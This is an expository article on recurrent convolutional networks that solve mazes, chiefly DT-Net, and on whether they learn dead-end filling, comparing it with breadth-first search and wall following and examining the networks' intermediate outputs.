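# Dead-end filling and the algorithms learned by recurrent maze-solving networks

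## What are recurrent maze-solving networks, and what were they trained to do?

A recurrent maze-solving network is a small neural network that takes in a picture of a maze and outputs a picture of the path through it by applying the same block of layers repeatedly. The best of these networks, trained only on mazes up to 9×9, solve 99×99 mazes if they run for longer. One of them, DT-Net, seems to do this by dead-end filling, erasing corridors that lead nowhere until only the path is left. *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues, 2024) compares DT-Net with a dead-end-filling program on about 143,000 mazes. The two gave the same output, right or wrong, 98.8% of the time.

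### The task and the training mazes

The input is a colour image of a maze with black walls and white corridors, with a red square and a green square marking the two endpoints. The target is a black-and-white image of the same size, white along the shortest path and black everywhere else. Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) point out in *Datasets for Studying Generalization from Easy to Hard Examples* that swapping the two endpoints leaves the target unchanged, because the path is the same in both directions.

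The network never produces a sequence of moves. It sorts pixels into two classes. For each pixel $i$ it puts out two scores, $s_i(0)$ for "off the path" and $s_i(1)$ for "on the path", and training lowers the cross-entropy between these scores and the correct labels $y_i$, averaged over all $N$ pixels:

$$\ell = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{s_i(y_i)}}{e^{s_i(0)}+e^{s_i(1)}}$$

The fraction is the probability that the network gives to the right class, so a confident mistake produces a large loss and a confident correct answer almost none. The formula has no term for whether the path is connected or how the network finds it. The test is stricter than the loss. *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues, 2021), the first paper to train recurrent networks on small mazes and test them on larger ones, counted a maze as solved only if every pixel of the output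 matched the labelled path.

The mazes are generated by randomized depth-first search on a square lattice of nodes. The generator starts at one node, moves to a random unvisited neighbour and opens the wall between them. When the current node has no unvisited neighbours, it backtracks until it reaches a node that does, and it stops once it has visited every node. Because it only opens walls to unvisited nodes, it never creates a loop. The result is called a perfect maze, in which exactly one path joins any two nodes, and its graph is a tree.

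The literature measures maze size in either nodes or cells. A lattice of g×g nodes becomes an n×n maze with n = 2g − 1, because the cells between neighbouring nodes also count. A 9×9 maze is therefore a lattice of 5×5 nodes. It has 49 open cells, 25 for the nodes and 24 for the openings that connect them. The drawing program gives each cell 2×2 pixels and adds a black border three pixels wide, so the image of a 9×9 maze is 24 pixels on a side.

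*Easy to Hard Data* (2021), the software package that distributes the mazes, has 50,000 training and 10,000 test mazes at the 9×9 size. Its August 2021 release replaced the earlier mazes with ones guaranteed to have a unique solution. The first networks may have trained on mazes without that guarantee, but DT-Net came after the change.

The sources disagree about whether the training mazes always start at a dead end. In their dataset paper, Schwarzschild and colleagues write that they pick two nodes at random as endpoints, and they mention no further condition. Schwarzschild (2023) repeats the passage in his dissertation, *Deep Thinking Systems*. Knutson and colleagues report that the start always has exactly one open neighbour, a condition called dead-end start. In *maze-dataset*, Ivanitskiy, Sandoval and colleagues (2025), who wrote the generator that Knutson's group used, also treat dead-end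 endpoints as part of reproducing the original data, but their paper shares four authors with Knutson's, so this is hardly independent confirmation.

The trained networks provide better evidence. Networks of DT-Net's type solve more than 99% of held-out mazes from their own training set. When Knutson and colleagues tested DT-Net on new 9×9 mazes, it solved all of those with a dead-end start but only 72% of those with an unrestricted start. If the training starts had been unrestricted, DT-Net would have had tens of thousands of such mazes to learn from, and the 72% would be very hard to explain. The generator probably required dead-end starts, a condition its published description leaves out.

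### One block, many iterations

Bansal, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, built DT-Net from three parts. Write $d$ for the maze image. An opening layer turns $d$ into a latent state $u_0$, an array as high and wide as the image but with 128 numbers at every pixel in place of three colours. A block of layers $T$ then updates this state $K$ times, and a closing part $P$ reads the output image from the last state:

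$$u_j = T(u_{j-1}, d)\ \text{ for } j = 1,\dots,K, \qquad \text{output} = P(u_K)$$

Every layer is a convolution, which computes the new value at each pixel as a weighted sum of the old values in the 3×3 patch around it. The weights are the same at every position, so a network trained on images 24 pixels wide can run unchanged on an image 1,608 pixels wide. Information moves only one pixel per layer, and $T$ has five layers, so in one iteration a cell can affect the state at most two and a half cells away. The network therefore needs many iterations to relate the far corners of a large maze, whatever method it uses.

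The network can run those iterations because its weights are tied, meaning that $T$ uses the same weights every time. An ordinary feed-forward network has separate weights for each layer and stops after the last one. The person running a weight-tied recurrent network can set $K$ to 30 in training and to 3,000 afterwards without adding to the network's 0.78 million weights.

The $d$ in $T(u_{j-1}, d)$ represents recall, the first of two changes that Bansal and colleagues made to the 2021 design. At each iteration, the network stacks the three colour channels of the original image with the 128 channels of the state, and one convolution reduces the result to 128 channels. Four more layers complete the block. In the 2021 networks, the image entered only once, at $u_0$, and each later state was computed only from the previous state.

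Their second change, progressive loss, concerns training. For each batch of mazes the procedure runs as follows.

1. Draw a random number $n$ between 0 and 29, and a random number $k$ between 1 and 30 − $n$.
2. Run the block $n$ times without recording anything for the weight update, so that the resulting half-finished state counts as a given.
3. Run the block $k$ more times from there and compute the loss on the output.
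4. Separately, run all 30 iterations from the beginning and compute the ordinary loss.
5. Update the weights on a weighted sum of the two losses.

A network trained this way has to improve whatever state it is given. It has no information about which iteration it is on, so it cannot use a method that works only at, say, the fifth. For mazes, a weight of 0.01 on the progressive term and 0.99 on the ordinary loss worked best.

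### Implicit networks

DT-Net stops after $K$ iterations, whatever condition its state is in. An implicit network has a different definition of its output. It looks for a fixed point, a state $u_\star$ that the next update leaves unchanged, and reads the answer from that:

$$u_\star = T(u_\star, d), \qquad \text{output} = P(u_\star)$$

The computer can find $u_\star$ by iterating $T$ until the state stops changing, or by giving the equation $T(u,d) - u = 0$ to a general equation solver.

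Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022), in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, trained implicit networks on 9×9 mazes and argued that success on larger mazes depends on path independence, meaning that a network reaches the same end state wherever it starts. They measured this by solving a maze, solving it again from the end state of a different maze, and scoring how closely the two results aligned, with 1 as a perfect score. On 13×13 mazes, a network that scored 1.00 solved every maze. Another that scored 0.32 solved 87%, but its accuracy fell to zero when the researchers searched for starting states that would make it fail.

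PI-Net is the strongest maze solver from that work. Its training encourages path independence by starting half of each batch from zeros and half from random noise, and by varying how long the solver runs. PI-Net and DT-Net each have 0.78 million weights, which makes them convenient to compare.

### From 13×13 to 801×801

In this literature, extrapolation means solving larger mazes by running a network for more iterations. In the first experiments, Schwarzschild and colleagues trained recurrent networks with 20 iterations on 9×9 mazes and tested them on 13×13 mazes. The networks solved about half, and with five extra iterations they solved more than 70% without retraining. Feed-forward networks did worse at every depth tested, but the gap at equal depth was not large (23% for feed-forward networks against 30% for recurrent ones at 44 layers), so the recurrent networks' main advantage was that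 they could run for more iterations.

Past a certain point, further iterations made the answers worse, a failure that Bansal and colleagues named overthinking. In their tests, networks of the 2021 design reached about 86% accuracy on 13×13 mazes at around 40 iterations, then declined. The networks solved none of the 59×59 mazes, which require far more iterations.

Bansal and colleagues added random noise to the network's state after the first iteration. Networks without recall never recovered, because the state held their only copy of the maze, while networks with recall still solved every 13×13 maze. In another experiment, they ran a network for 50 iterations on one maze, then put the resulting state into a run on a different maze. A network with both recall and progressive loss discarded the old solution and solved the new maze after 29 iterations on average. Slight errors also build up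 over hundreds of updates in ordinary long runs, and recall gives each iteration the means to correct them.

Most of the improvement came from recall. Without it, no network solved any 59×59 mazes, with or without progressive loss. Networks with recall alone solved 83% on average, with a spread of 15 points. Adding progressive loss raised the average to 97% and cut the spread to less than one point. These averages slightly overstate the method's performance because Bansal and colleagues left out the networks that failed to reach 99% accuracy on their training mazes, about one in five of those with recall.

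They then tested larger mazes, up to the limit of their hardware. On 201×201 mazes the network solved 74 of 100. Of the 26 failures, 20 had a single wrong pixel out of 166,464, and none had more than seven. They also show one solved 801×801 maze, whose lattice has about 160,000 nodes, compared with 25 in a training maze. The main text gives 20,000 iterations for that run, but a caption in the appendix gives 10,000. Both give a depth of about 100,000 layers, which fits 20,000 iterations at five layers each.

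Knutson and colleagues repeated the test with the pretrained networks, using 100 new mazes at each of ten sizes from 9×9 to 99×99. All the mazes were perfect and started at a dead end. A single DT-Net network solved every maze when run for 3,000 iterations. This is better than the 97% reported for 59×59 mazes in the original work, but that figure is an average over several networks run for at most about 1,000 iterations.

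PI-Net was nearly perfect on the smaller mazes but less accurate above 59×59. Increasing the iterations from 1,000 to 3,000 changed nothing, so it had already converged, sometimes to wrong answers. The errors may be partly due to its equation solver, which stores a limited number of past states to guide its search. With the limit of 40 in the published code, PI-Net failed on all 49×49 mazes, and Knutson and colleagues had to raise the limit to 1,000 to get good results.

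In the retest, DT-Net's latent state usually ended up alternating between two points, and its output was still correct. This differs somewhat from Bansal and colleagues' explanation that DT-Net is stable because it converges to a fixed point.

A network that generalises from mazes of 25 nodes to mazes of 160,000 must be applying a general procedure rather than recalling its training mazes. The architecture requires each step to use only a small neighbourhood and to work the same way everywhere in the maze and at every iteration. Flooding outward from the start and dead-end filling both meet these requirements. The experiment with exchanged states shows that the procedure must also be able to restore cells that an earlier state had ruled out, whereas textbook dead-end filling only erases cells. Accuracy on perfect mazes cannot show which algorithm the network learned, because such a maze has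 only one path and every correct algorithm finds it.

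## How does dead-end filling work, and why do loops defeat it?

Dead-end filling solves a maze by closing every corridor that leads nowhere. A dead end is a cell with only one open neighbour. Unless it is the start or the goal, no route between the two needs it, because anyone who entered would have to leave the way they came. A program can therefore treat the cell as wall. If that leaves the next cell with only one open neighbour, the program fills that cell too, and it continues until none are left to fill. In a perfect maze, which has no loops, only the path from start to goal remains. If the maze has loops, they remain too, because a loop has no dead end where filling could start.

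### The rule

Write $x_i = 1$ if cell $i$ is open and $x_i = 0$ if it is wall or filled. Write $e_i = 1$ for the start S and the goal G, and $e_i = 0$ everywhere else. Let $s_i$ be the number of open cells among the four neighbours above, below, left and right. In each round all cells update at once:

$$x_i \leftarrow \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x_i = 1 \text{ and } (e_i = 1 \text{ or } s_i \ge 2)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

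The rule is much older than the networks. Nayfeh described it in 1993 in *Cellular Automata for Solving Mazes* as a cellular automaton, a grid in which every cell repeatedly updates from its own state and its neighbours' states. Nayfeh's version, in which an open cell with three or more walls around it becomes a wall, is the same rule on a square grid.

In a small example maze, the path is a row of four cells, S–a–b–G. Cell c sits above a, and cell d above c, so a–c–d is a side branch. The table gives the number of open neighbours for each cell.

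| Cell | At the start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| b | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| G | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| c | 2 | 1 | filled |
| d | 1 | filled | filled |

S, G and d all start with one open neighbour, but S and G are exempt, so round 1 fills only d. That leaves c with one open neighbour, and round 2 fills it. A third round changes nothing, and the maze is solved.

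If a side branch forks, the cell at the fork has three open neighbours, so it stays open until all but one of its passages have closed. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* (Garriga-Alonso) describes the same delay at junctions in a trained network that appears to follow this rule.

The filling order doesn't affect the result. Filling a cell can only lower its neighbours' counts, so a cell that is due for filling stays due until it is filled. Nayfeh's program uses this by overwriting cells as it scans the grid, and can fill a whole corridor in one scan if the scan follows the corridor from its dead end. Cells only change from open to filled, so the process must stop. A user can interrupt it after any round and restart it later from the grid alone.

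The rule cannot undo a mistake. Suppose noise fills one cell in the middle of a solved path. Its two neighbours are now dead ends, and the following rounds erase the path in both directions until only S and G are left. DT-Net does not have this weakness, since it recovered from exchanged states.

### Why it works on perfect mazes

The first of the proof's two steps is to show that the rule never fills a cell on the path. Every path cell between S and G has two neighbours that are also on the path, so the rule could fill it only after filling one of them. Therefore, no path cell can be the first one the rule fills.

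The second step is to show that no other cells remain. The remaining cells contain no loop, because the maze had none. A walk through any connected group of two or more of them, without turning back, can therefore never revisit a cell, so it must end at a leaf, which is a cell with only one neighbour. Walking the other way leads to a second leaf. Once the rule has stopped, only S and G can have fewer than two neighbours, so all the remaining cells must belong to a single tree whose two leaves are S and G. A fork in that tree would create a third leaf, so the tree is a single line from S to G, which is the path.

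This argument holds however many neighbours S has. If three corridors leave the start, the rule fills the two wrong ones like any others. True dead-end filling would therefore not lose accuracy on mazes with unrestricted starts, as Knutson and colleagues found that DT-Net does.

Filling in this order also lets the rule decide each cell from its neighbours, without looking at distant cells. Inside a long corridor, a cell on the path has the same immediate surroundings as a cell on a dead branch. Once the rule has filled the branch up to the next cell, that cell has become a dead end and can be filled too. Kim and No (2026), in *The Confidence Shortcut*, tested whether this order helps a different kind of network. They trained small masked diffusion models, which can fill in blanks in any order, to label each cell of a perfect maze as on or off the path. By default, such a model fills in the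 labels it is most confident about first. When they made the same models follow the dead-end-filling order instead, accuracy on mazes with an unbroken stretch of at least 60 path cells rose from 93% to 100%. For a variant whose training had favoured easy labels, it rose from 56% to 100%.

The ordinary model benefited only on hard cases and lost up to five points on some sets of mazes with shorter corridors. The order also reveals part of the solution, because a dead-end-filling program computed it beforehand and any cell that comes early is off the path. The experiment is good evidence that the order suits the task, but it doesn't show whether a network would find that order by itself.

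### What survives in a maze with loops

The first step of the proof holds in every maze, so the rule never fills any part of a route from S to G that visits no cell twice, however long the route is. Dead-end filling can therefore fail only by leaving too many cells open.

The second step fails because a group of cells that contains a loop need not have any leaves. In general, dead-end filling leaves the largest set of open cells that contains S and G and in which every other cell has at least two neighbours in the set. Any set with this property survives whole, because S and G are exempt from filling and no other cell in the set can be the first to be filled while it still has two open neighbours there. The cells left at the end also have the property, since otherwise the rule would fill more of them, so they form the largest such set. If S and G were not exempt, this set would be what graph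 theorists call the 2-core of the graph.

The rule needs no exemption for S and G if an extra corridor outside the maze joins them. Each endpoint then has one more neighbour, so the rule can treat it like any other cell. In a perfect maze, this corridor and the path from S to G form the only loop, so filling the dead ends leaves just the corridor and the path. Dead-end filling can therefore be seen as a way to find loops, which is why it also keeps any loops the maze already has.

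A cell stays unfilled if it lies on a loop, or on a corridor that connects any two of the start, the goal and the loops. This produces two kinds of wrong answer.

In the first, a ring hangs off the path. If cell d in the small maze above were part of a ring of eight cells around a single block of wall, it would have three open neighbours, and c and the other seven ring cells would have two each. The rule would then fill nothing. Its output would have 13 open cells, although the path has only four and entering the ring doesn't help in getting from S to G. Cell c is not part of a loop, but it would stay open because it connects the path to one.

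In the second, two routes lead to the goal. A corridor from S meets the same kind of ring at one corner, and another corridor leaves for G from the next corner. The shorter route between the two corners passes through one cell, and the longer route passes through five. All of these cells have at least two open neighbours, so the output shows both routes, while the correct answer omits the five cells on the longer one.

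Nayfeh writes that the free cells at the end "denote the solution path or paths", which is right for the second case but wrong for the first. Nayfeh also claims that the method can tell when a maze has no solution, but this is reliable only for mazes without loops. An unsolvable maze without loops fills in completely except for its endpoints, whereas a ring stays open whether or not the maze has a solution. Walter Pullen's catalogue of maze algorithms on the website Astrolog is more accurate. It lists dead-end filling as leaving "All +", meaning every solution and possibly some passages that aren't on any solution.

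Wide spaces cause the same problem. In an open room of 2×2 cells, each cell has two open neighbours, so the room acts as a loop. The method needs corridors one cell wide, as Nayfeh assumes.

It takes very few loops to make the rule fail. Knutson and colleagues add them by percolation, opening each remaining wall of a perfect maze with probability $p$. Every wall opened this way creates a loop, because the maze already had a path between the cells on either side. A lattice of $g \times g$ nodes has $2g(g-1)$ places for a wall between neighbours, and a perfect maze opens $g^2 - 1$ of them, which leaves $(g-1)^2$ closed. A shortest path never contains a loop, so dead-end filling gets the maze exactly right only if all of these walls stay closed:

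$$\Pr(\text{correct}) = (1-p)^{(g-1)^2}$$

A 9×9 maze has 16 such walls, and the rule solves about 85% of these mazes at $p = 0.01$ and 19% at $p = 0.1$. A 99×99 maze has 2,401, and the rule solves only 9% of these even at $p = 0.001$. Understanding Search's *iterated backfilling*, a programming notebook for the maze-dataset package, applies the rule to mazes of 10×10 nodes at $p = 0.01$. By the same formula, somewhat more than half of such mazes contain a loop.

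The solver needs information from further away, because a better local count would not solve the problem. Halfway along a corridor, a cell has exactly two open neighbours whether it is on a useless ring or on the only path. A rule that filled the ring cell on that basis would also fill the path cell, and so would destroy the answer on perfect mazes.

Astrolog describes several ways to handle loops. Pullen's cul-de-sac filler looks for a junction where two passages join to form a ring with no other junctions on it. It adds a wall there to turn the ring into a long dead end, then runs ordinary dead-end filling. This removes such rings but doesn't handle more tangled sections. The blind alley filler sends a wall-following robot down each passage from each junction and seals the passage if the robot comes back the same way. It leaves exactly the possible solutions, including the long ones, but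 is slow.

### The rule as a small convolution

Because the rule uses only a cell and its four neighbours, and is the same everywhere, a convolutional network can carry it out. The count $s$ is itself a convolution of $x$, with weight 1 on each of the four neighbours and 0 on the centre and corners. Two further operations complete a round:

$$z = \mathrm{clip}(s + 2e - 1,\ 0,\ 1), \qquad x \leftarrow \mathrm{ReLU}(x + z - 1)$$

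Here $\mathrm{ReLU}(t) = \max(0, t)$, the standard nonlinearity in such networks, and clip replaces values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1. For an ordinary cell with at most one open neighbour, $s - 1$ is at most 0, so $z = 0$. With two or more open neighbours, $z = 1$. At the start and the goal, the term $2e$ adds 2, so $z = 1$ however many neighbours are open. The second formula gives 1 only if $x$ and $z$ are both 1, so an open cell stays open if $z = 1$, and a filled cell stays filled. In the example above, d has $x = 1$, $s = 1$ and $e = 0$, so $z = 0$ and its new value is 0.

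The clip can be built from two ReLUs, since $\mathrm{clip}(t, 0, 1) = \mathrm{ReLU}(t) - \mathrm{ReLU}(t - 1)$. One layer can compute both ReLUs and pass $x$ along unchanged, and a second layer can combine the three. The two layers need 17 nonzero weights and biases, compared with 0.78 million in DT-Net. They also need the endpoint markers $e$ in every round, and recall supplies them.

One iteration of DT-Net carries information at most two and a half cells, so it can perform at most two rounds of the rule. The 30 iterations used in training could therefore perform up to 60 rounds. Sixty rounds are always enough for a 9×9 maze, because each round fills at least one of its 49 open cells.

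The construction shows that the architecture can implement dead-end filling, but it doesn't show that training produces it. The rule can also be written in other forms to look for in trained weights, including an energy function, which is a single number that falls as the dead ends disappear.

### Breadth-first search and wall following

A network of this kind could also have learned breadth-first search, the usual method for finding a shortest path. C. Y. Lee's 1961 version, designed for routing wires, has two phases. In the wave expansion, the program marks the start with 0, its open neighbours with 1, their unmarked open neighbours with 2, and so on until a mark reaches the goal. In the backtrace, it begins at the goal and repeatedly steps to a neighbour with a lower mark until it reaches the start.

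Earle, Togelius and colleagues (2023), in *Pathfinding Neural Cellular Automata*, built this by hand as a repeated convolution with ReLUs, feeding the maze in again at every step. In their design, floods spread from the start and the goal simultaneously, and each cell has a channel for each flood. A further channel stores the cell's age, the number of steps since a flood first reached it. Where the floods meet, the network begins to mark the path. It then extends the path outward to any neighbour whose age is exactly one greater, using four more channels to check the four directions. The two-way flood halves the number of steps in exchange for a few extra channels. (The networks that Earle and colleagues trained did not simply copy this design. One of them first activated all the open cells and then gradually pruned away those off the path.)

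Breadth-first search needs more memory per cell than the single bit of dead-end filling, though less than storing full ages would take. On a square grid, the distance marks of neighbouring cells always differ by one, so a program can store only the remainder after division by three and still know which neighbour is closer to the start. Counting "unmarked", each cell has four possible states. The program must also track which phase it is in, because the marks can't be used to find the path until the wave has reached the goal.

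How many rounds each method needs depends on the maze. Dead-end filling works on all branches at once, so it takes as many rounds as the deepest dead branch has cells, counted from where it joins the path to its furthest tip. Breadth-first search takes as many rounds as the path has steps, and the same number again for the backtrace. Kim and No show a small maze of 3×3 nodes in which the path has 12 steps and two side branches have two cells each. Dead-end filling solves it in two rounds. Lee's breadth-first search needs 12 rounds out and 12 back, and a flood from both ends needs six out and six back.

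The flood can also be faster than the filling. If the goal is two steps from the start and a 40-cell dead-end corridor branches off, the flood reaches the goal in two rounds while the filling takes 40. The training mazes come from randomized depth-first search, which according to Astrolog produces few but long dead ends and usually a long, winding solution, so neither method is clearly faster in all of them.

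Wall following means keeping one hand on the wall. A single walker needs only its position and direction, plus marks on the cells it visits if it is to draw the path afterwards. In a perfect maze, the cells it passed only once form the solution, because it passes the cells of a detour more than once. Wall following takes 16 steps in Kim and No's maze with either hand. Because the steps have to happen one after another, updating thousands of cells at the same time does not speed it up.

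Wall following can fail in a maze with loops. If the goal's walls are not connected to the wall the walker is touching, the walker circles back to where it began. Fahmi and Suroso (2022), in *A Simulation-Based Study of Maze-Solving-Robot Navigation for Educational Purposes*, ran simulated robots 100 times in each of six mazes. When the maze had loops and the goal was in the centre, the wall follower never reached it.

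The dead-end-filling robot had a map on which the dead ends were already blocked, and it chose at random wherever more than one passage remained. It always reached the goal, but its speed depended on the maze. With the goal in the centre and no loops, it took 130 steps, compared with 730 for the wall follower. In the maze with only loops, there were no dead ends to block, and the robot took 1,461 steps on average, not much better than the 1,626 steps taken by a robot that turned at random everywhere. With the exit in a corner, it did slightly worse than the random robot.

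| | Dead-end filling | Breadth-first search | Wall following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | One bit per cell | A distance mark per cell, or its remainder | The walker's position and direction, plus marks to draw the path |
| Parallel rounds | Height of the tallest dead branch | Path length out and back, or half that from both ends | No parallel version; one step at a time |
| Mazes with loops | Leaves every loop open | Solves them | May never reach the goal |
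| Shortest path | Only if there are no loops | Always | Guaranteed only if there are no loops |

Dead-end filling and breadth-first search also work together. The collision solver in Astrolog's catalogue floods the maze from the start and builds a wall wherever two fronts meet in a corridor, which cuts a loop at the point where both ways round are equally long. It then fills the dead ends this creates and repeats until no fronts collide. This leaves all the shortest paths and no others, because the flood provides the distance information that dead-end filling cannot get by counting neighbours.

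## What do the networks' intermediate outputs show?

Dead-end filling and breadth-first search give the same answer on a perfect maze, but their intermediate steps differ. Dead-end filling erases each dead branch from its tip inward, while breadth-first search can't mark any of the path until it has reached the goal. Pictures of a network's output after every iteration could therefore show which method the network resembles. The published pictures mostly fit dead-end filling, but they cover only a handful of mazes, and the researchers judged them by eye.

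These pictures need no extra training. The closing part $P$ normally reads the output from the last state, but it can read any earlier state too. For pixel $i$ after iteration $j$, subtract the "off the path" score from the "on the path" score:

$$\Delta_i^{(j)} = s_i^{(j)}(1) - s_i^{(j)}(0), \qquad \Pr(\text{on the path}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta_i^{(j)}}}$$

A difference of 0 means a 50% probability that the pixel is on the path, 3 means 95%, and −3 means 5%.

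### Two routes become one

Schwarzschild and colleagues published the first such pictures in 2021, using a network trained with six iterations. The output showed two routes at iteration 4, but only one remained by iteration 7, when the output matched the target. At iteration 9 a few pixels flipped, a small case of overthinking. Schwarzschild reprinted the example in his dissertation and called it representative.

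If this maze was perfect, the other "route" must have been at least partly a dead end that the network had not yet erased, which would fit dead-end filling. However, the first networks may have trained on mazes that could have more than one solution. If both routes led to the goal, dead-end filling would have kept both, so the narrowing would be evidence against it.

The early pictures are also less reliable than the late ones. This network was trained without progressive loss, so training scored only the output of the last iteration. $P$ was therefore not trained to produce a sensible image from the state at iteration 4.

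### Back-filling and spreading paint

In 2023 a team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, was studying how transformers (the type of network behind most language models) solve mazes. The team's hypotheses included a short description of a recurrent convolutional network trained on maze images. The network seemed to solve mazes without loops by "back-filling", the team's name for the removal rule of dead-end filling. The team gave no pictures or counts to support this. Its leader, Michael Ivanitskiy, later worked with Knutson on the large comparison of DT-Net with dead-end filling, so the description and the comparison shouldn't count as independent discoveries.

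In February 2023, while working with the AI safety organisation FAR AI, Adrià Garriga-Alonso trained a network with DT-Net's architecture on 9×9 mazes and ran it on one 33×33 maze. He plotted the score difference $\Delta$ after each of 40 iterations, with bright colours for positive values and dark ones for negative, and published the result later. From these images he inferred roughly the following procedure.

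1. Find the clear dead ends, which are open cells with wall on three of their four sides.
2. Paint the start and the goal positive, and the dead ends negative.
3. At each iteration, spread the paint along the corridors, as in a flood fill.
4. At a junction, wait until paint has arrived along every passage but one.
5. If all the paint that has arrived is negative, paint the junction negative. If any of it is positive, paint the junction positive. Then continue.

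The network could do the first step using only a cell and its eight neighbors. In a maze built on a lattice of nodes, the four cells diagonal to a node are always wall, so a dead end has wall in seven of the eight cells around it.

Garriga-Alonso argues that paint stopped at a junction always starts spreading again because the maze is a tree. The proof for dead-end filling also applies here, since any cells left unpainted would have to contain a loop. In a maze with loops, the paint stops permanently, and the cells of each loop stay unpainted.

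He learned only afterwards, from Wikipedia's page on maze-solving algorithms, that this method already had a name, dead-end filling. This makes his account a little more convincing, since he wasn't checking the pictures against a known algorithm. He was looking for networks that plan, and he says this one is technically a learned optimizer, though a very limited one.

He also gives a reason to expect the networks to learn dead-end filling. Progressive loss rewards good answers after any number of iterations, so training should favour whichever algorithm needs the fewest. This argument is weaker evidence than the pictures, because Bansal and colleagues gave the progressive term very little weight for mazes, and dead-end filling is not always faster than a flood.

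### How painting differs from removal

Under the removal rule, a cell is either open or filled, whereas in painting it can be positive, negative or undecided. The difference appears even in the small maze from the previous section, where the path is S–a–b–G and the side branch c–d leaves from a.

| Cell | Removal, round 1 | Removal, round 2 | Painting, at the outset | Painting, step 1 | Painting, step 2 |
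|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | open | open | positive | positive | positive |
| a | open | open | undecided | undecided | positive |
| b | open | open | undecided | positive | positive |
| G | open | open | positive | positive | positive |
| c | open | filled | undecided | negative | negative |
| d | filled | filled | negative | negative | negative |

If the network only removes cells, the path cells start open and never change, so a plot of $\Delta$ should show the whole path equally bright from the beginning. If the network paints, the path grows from its two ends, and the junction at a stays undecided until step 2, when it already has a positive cell on either side. The plot should then show bright stretches growing out of the start and the goal.

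Turning the scores into a black-and-white image can hide this difference. If undecided cells come out white, both methods usually blacken the same cells in the same order. DT-Net leaves loops white, as painting would if undecided cells counted as white. Pictures that show only the final choice for each pixel therefore cannot distinguish the two accounts, but Garriga-Alonso's plots of the score difference could in principle.

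Removal solves Kim and No's small maze in two rounds, but painting needs at least six because positive paint has to reach the middle of the path from both ends.

Garriga-Alonso offers his procedure only as a rough account, and taken literally it fails at some junctions. Suppose that positive paint from the start and positive paint from the goal meet at a junction whose third passage is a long dead end. The junction correctly turns positive, but the positive paint then continues into the dead end. A correct version has to keep track of how many endpoints lie behind the paint. Let $m_{i\to j}$ be the paint that passes from cell $i$ to its neighbour $j$, with 1 for positive and 0 for negative, and let $e_i = 1$ at the start and the goal as before. Then

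$$m_{i\to j} = e_i + \sum_{k \ne j} m_{k\to i} \pmod 2$$

where $k$ runs over the other open neighbours of $i$. The step between $i$ and $j$ is on the path exactly when $m_{i\to j} = 1$, because one endpoint then lies on each side of it. Two positive arrivals add up to 0, so negative paint enters the dead end.

Corrected painting and removal predict different clearing times for the earlier case of a 40-cell dead-end corridor beside a two-step path. Removal needs 40 rounds. Corrected painting needs about 20 because it clears the corridor from both ends at once. It can start clearing from the junction almost as soon as it begins, because information that both endpoints lie outside the corridor reaches the junction within the first few rounds.

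A similar problem arises when the start has several open neighbours. The literal procedure would send positive paint down every corridor from the start, including those that lead only to dead ends, whereas removing dead ends would work as usual. DT-Net has trouble with such starts, but that alone doesn't show that it spreads paint.

The order in the pictures is also partly a consequence of the architecture. A network that moves information a short distance per iteration can rule out a cell in a dead branch only once it has information from every tip beyond the cell, none of which leads to an endpoint, or information that both endpoints lie the other way. Near the tip of a branch, the information from the tip usually arrives first, so any local method that erases cells as soon as it can will often work from the tips inward. This order is evidence against a method that floods the maze and then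 traces back, but it doesn't distinguish the removal rule from other local methods.

### NeuralSolver

Esteves, Vasco and Melo (2024), in *NeuralSolver*, found a similar order in a different kind of recurrent network. The network repeats a convolutional LSTM, a layer with learned gates that control how much of the old state to keep at each iteration. Like DT-Net, it has recall, but for the maze task in these pictures it outputs only the next move (up, down, left or right), not an image of the path. After training on images 7 to 15 pixels wide, it chose the right move in every 129-pixel-wide test maze, in all ten training runs.

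Because there is no output image to plot, Esteves and colleagues plotted the state. At each iteration, they compared the state at every position with its value at the final iteration, coloring positions that still differed blue and those that matched white. The plot shows when each position stops changing but not how the network has classified it.

The dead ends stopped changing first, and the white area grew inward from them. In a maze 35 pixels wide, the cells that were still blue at iteration 90 formed the shortest path from the player to the goal. The network settled on the correct move only once the state around the player had stopped changing. In a maze 61 pixels wide, it found the correct move before the whole path had emerged. The researchers conclude that the network "appears to learn a parallel algorithm that starts with the dead ends".

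This pattern counts against a simple flood from the goal, in which the cells nearest the goal would settle first. It also fits painting better than pure removal. Under removal, a path cell has its final value from the beginning, so a state that stored only "open" or "filled" would show the path as white at once. In NeuralSolver the path settled last, so its state must hold more than that. This may be because the network needs the direction of the goal to choose a move, and that information has to travel along the path to the player. A network that draws the path doesn't need this information, so the late settling may not occur in DT-Net.

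Esteves and colleagues also trained the same architecture to choose a move towards a goal in an open field without walls. On this task, the change in the network's state spread outward from the goal in a rounded shape, so the architecture does not produce the inward order on every task.

### Do the steps themselves match?

Knutson and colleagues distinguish two ways a network can agree with an algorithm. They compare final outputs to test whether the network "emulates" dead-end filling. The agreement would be stronger if the network also matched the algorithm's intermediate states step by step. They cite a 2023 manuscript by Schwarzschild, McLeish and colleagues, *Algorithm Design for Learned Algorithms*, as "some evidence" of this stronger agreement. They don't describe the evidence, and their reference list gives no journal or conference for the manuscript. Schwarzschild's dissertation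 from the same year has no chapter with that title. A one-line citation is not enough to establish that the intermediate states match.

A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2022), in *deep thinking*, released DT-Net's code together with a network already trained on 9×9 mazes. For each cell off the path in a perfect maze, let $f_i$ be the round in which the removal rule fills it. A tip has $f_i = 1$, and every other cell in a dead branch has

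$$f_i = 1 + \max_k f_k$$

where $k$ runs over its neighbours deeper in the branch. Let $t_i$ be the iteration after which the network's $\Delta_i$ stays negative. If the network follows the rule step by step, cells with a larger $f_i$ should also have a larger $t_i$, over thousands of mazes and not just in one. Long dead branches beside short paths would be the most useful cases. There, the removal rule clears the cells at the mouth last, while corrected painting clears them early.

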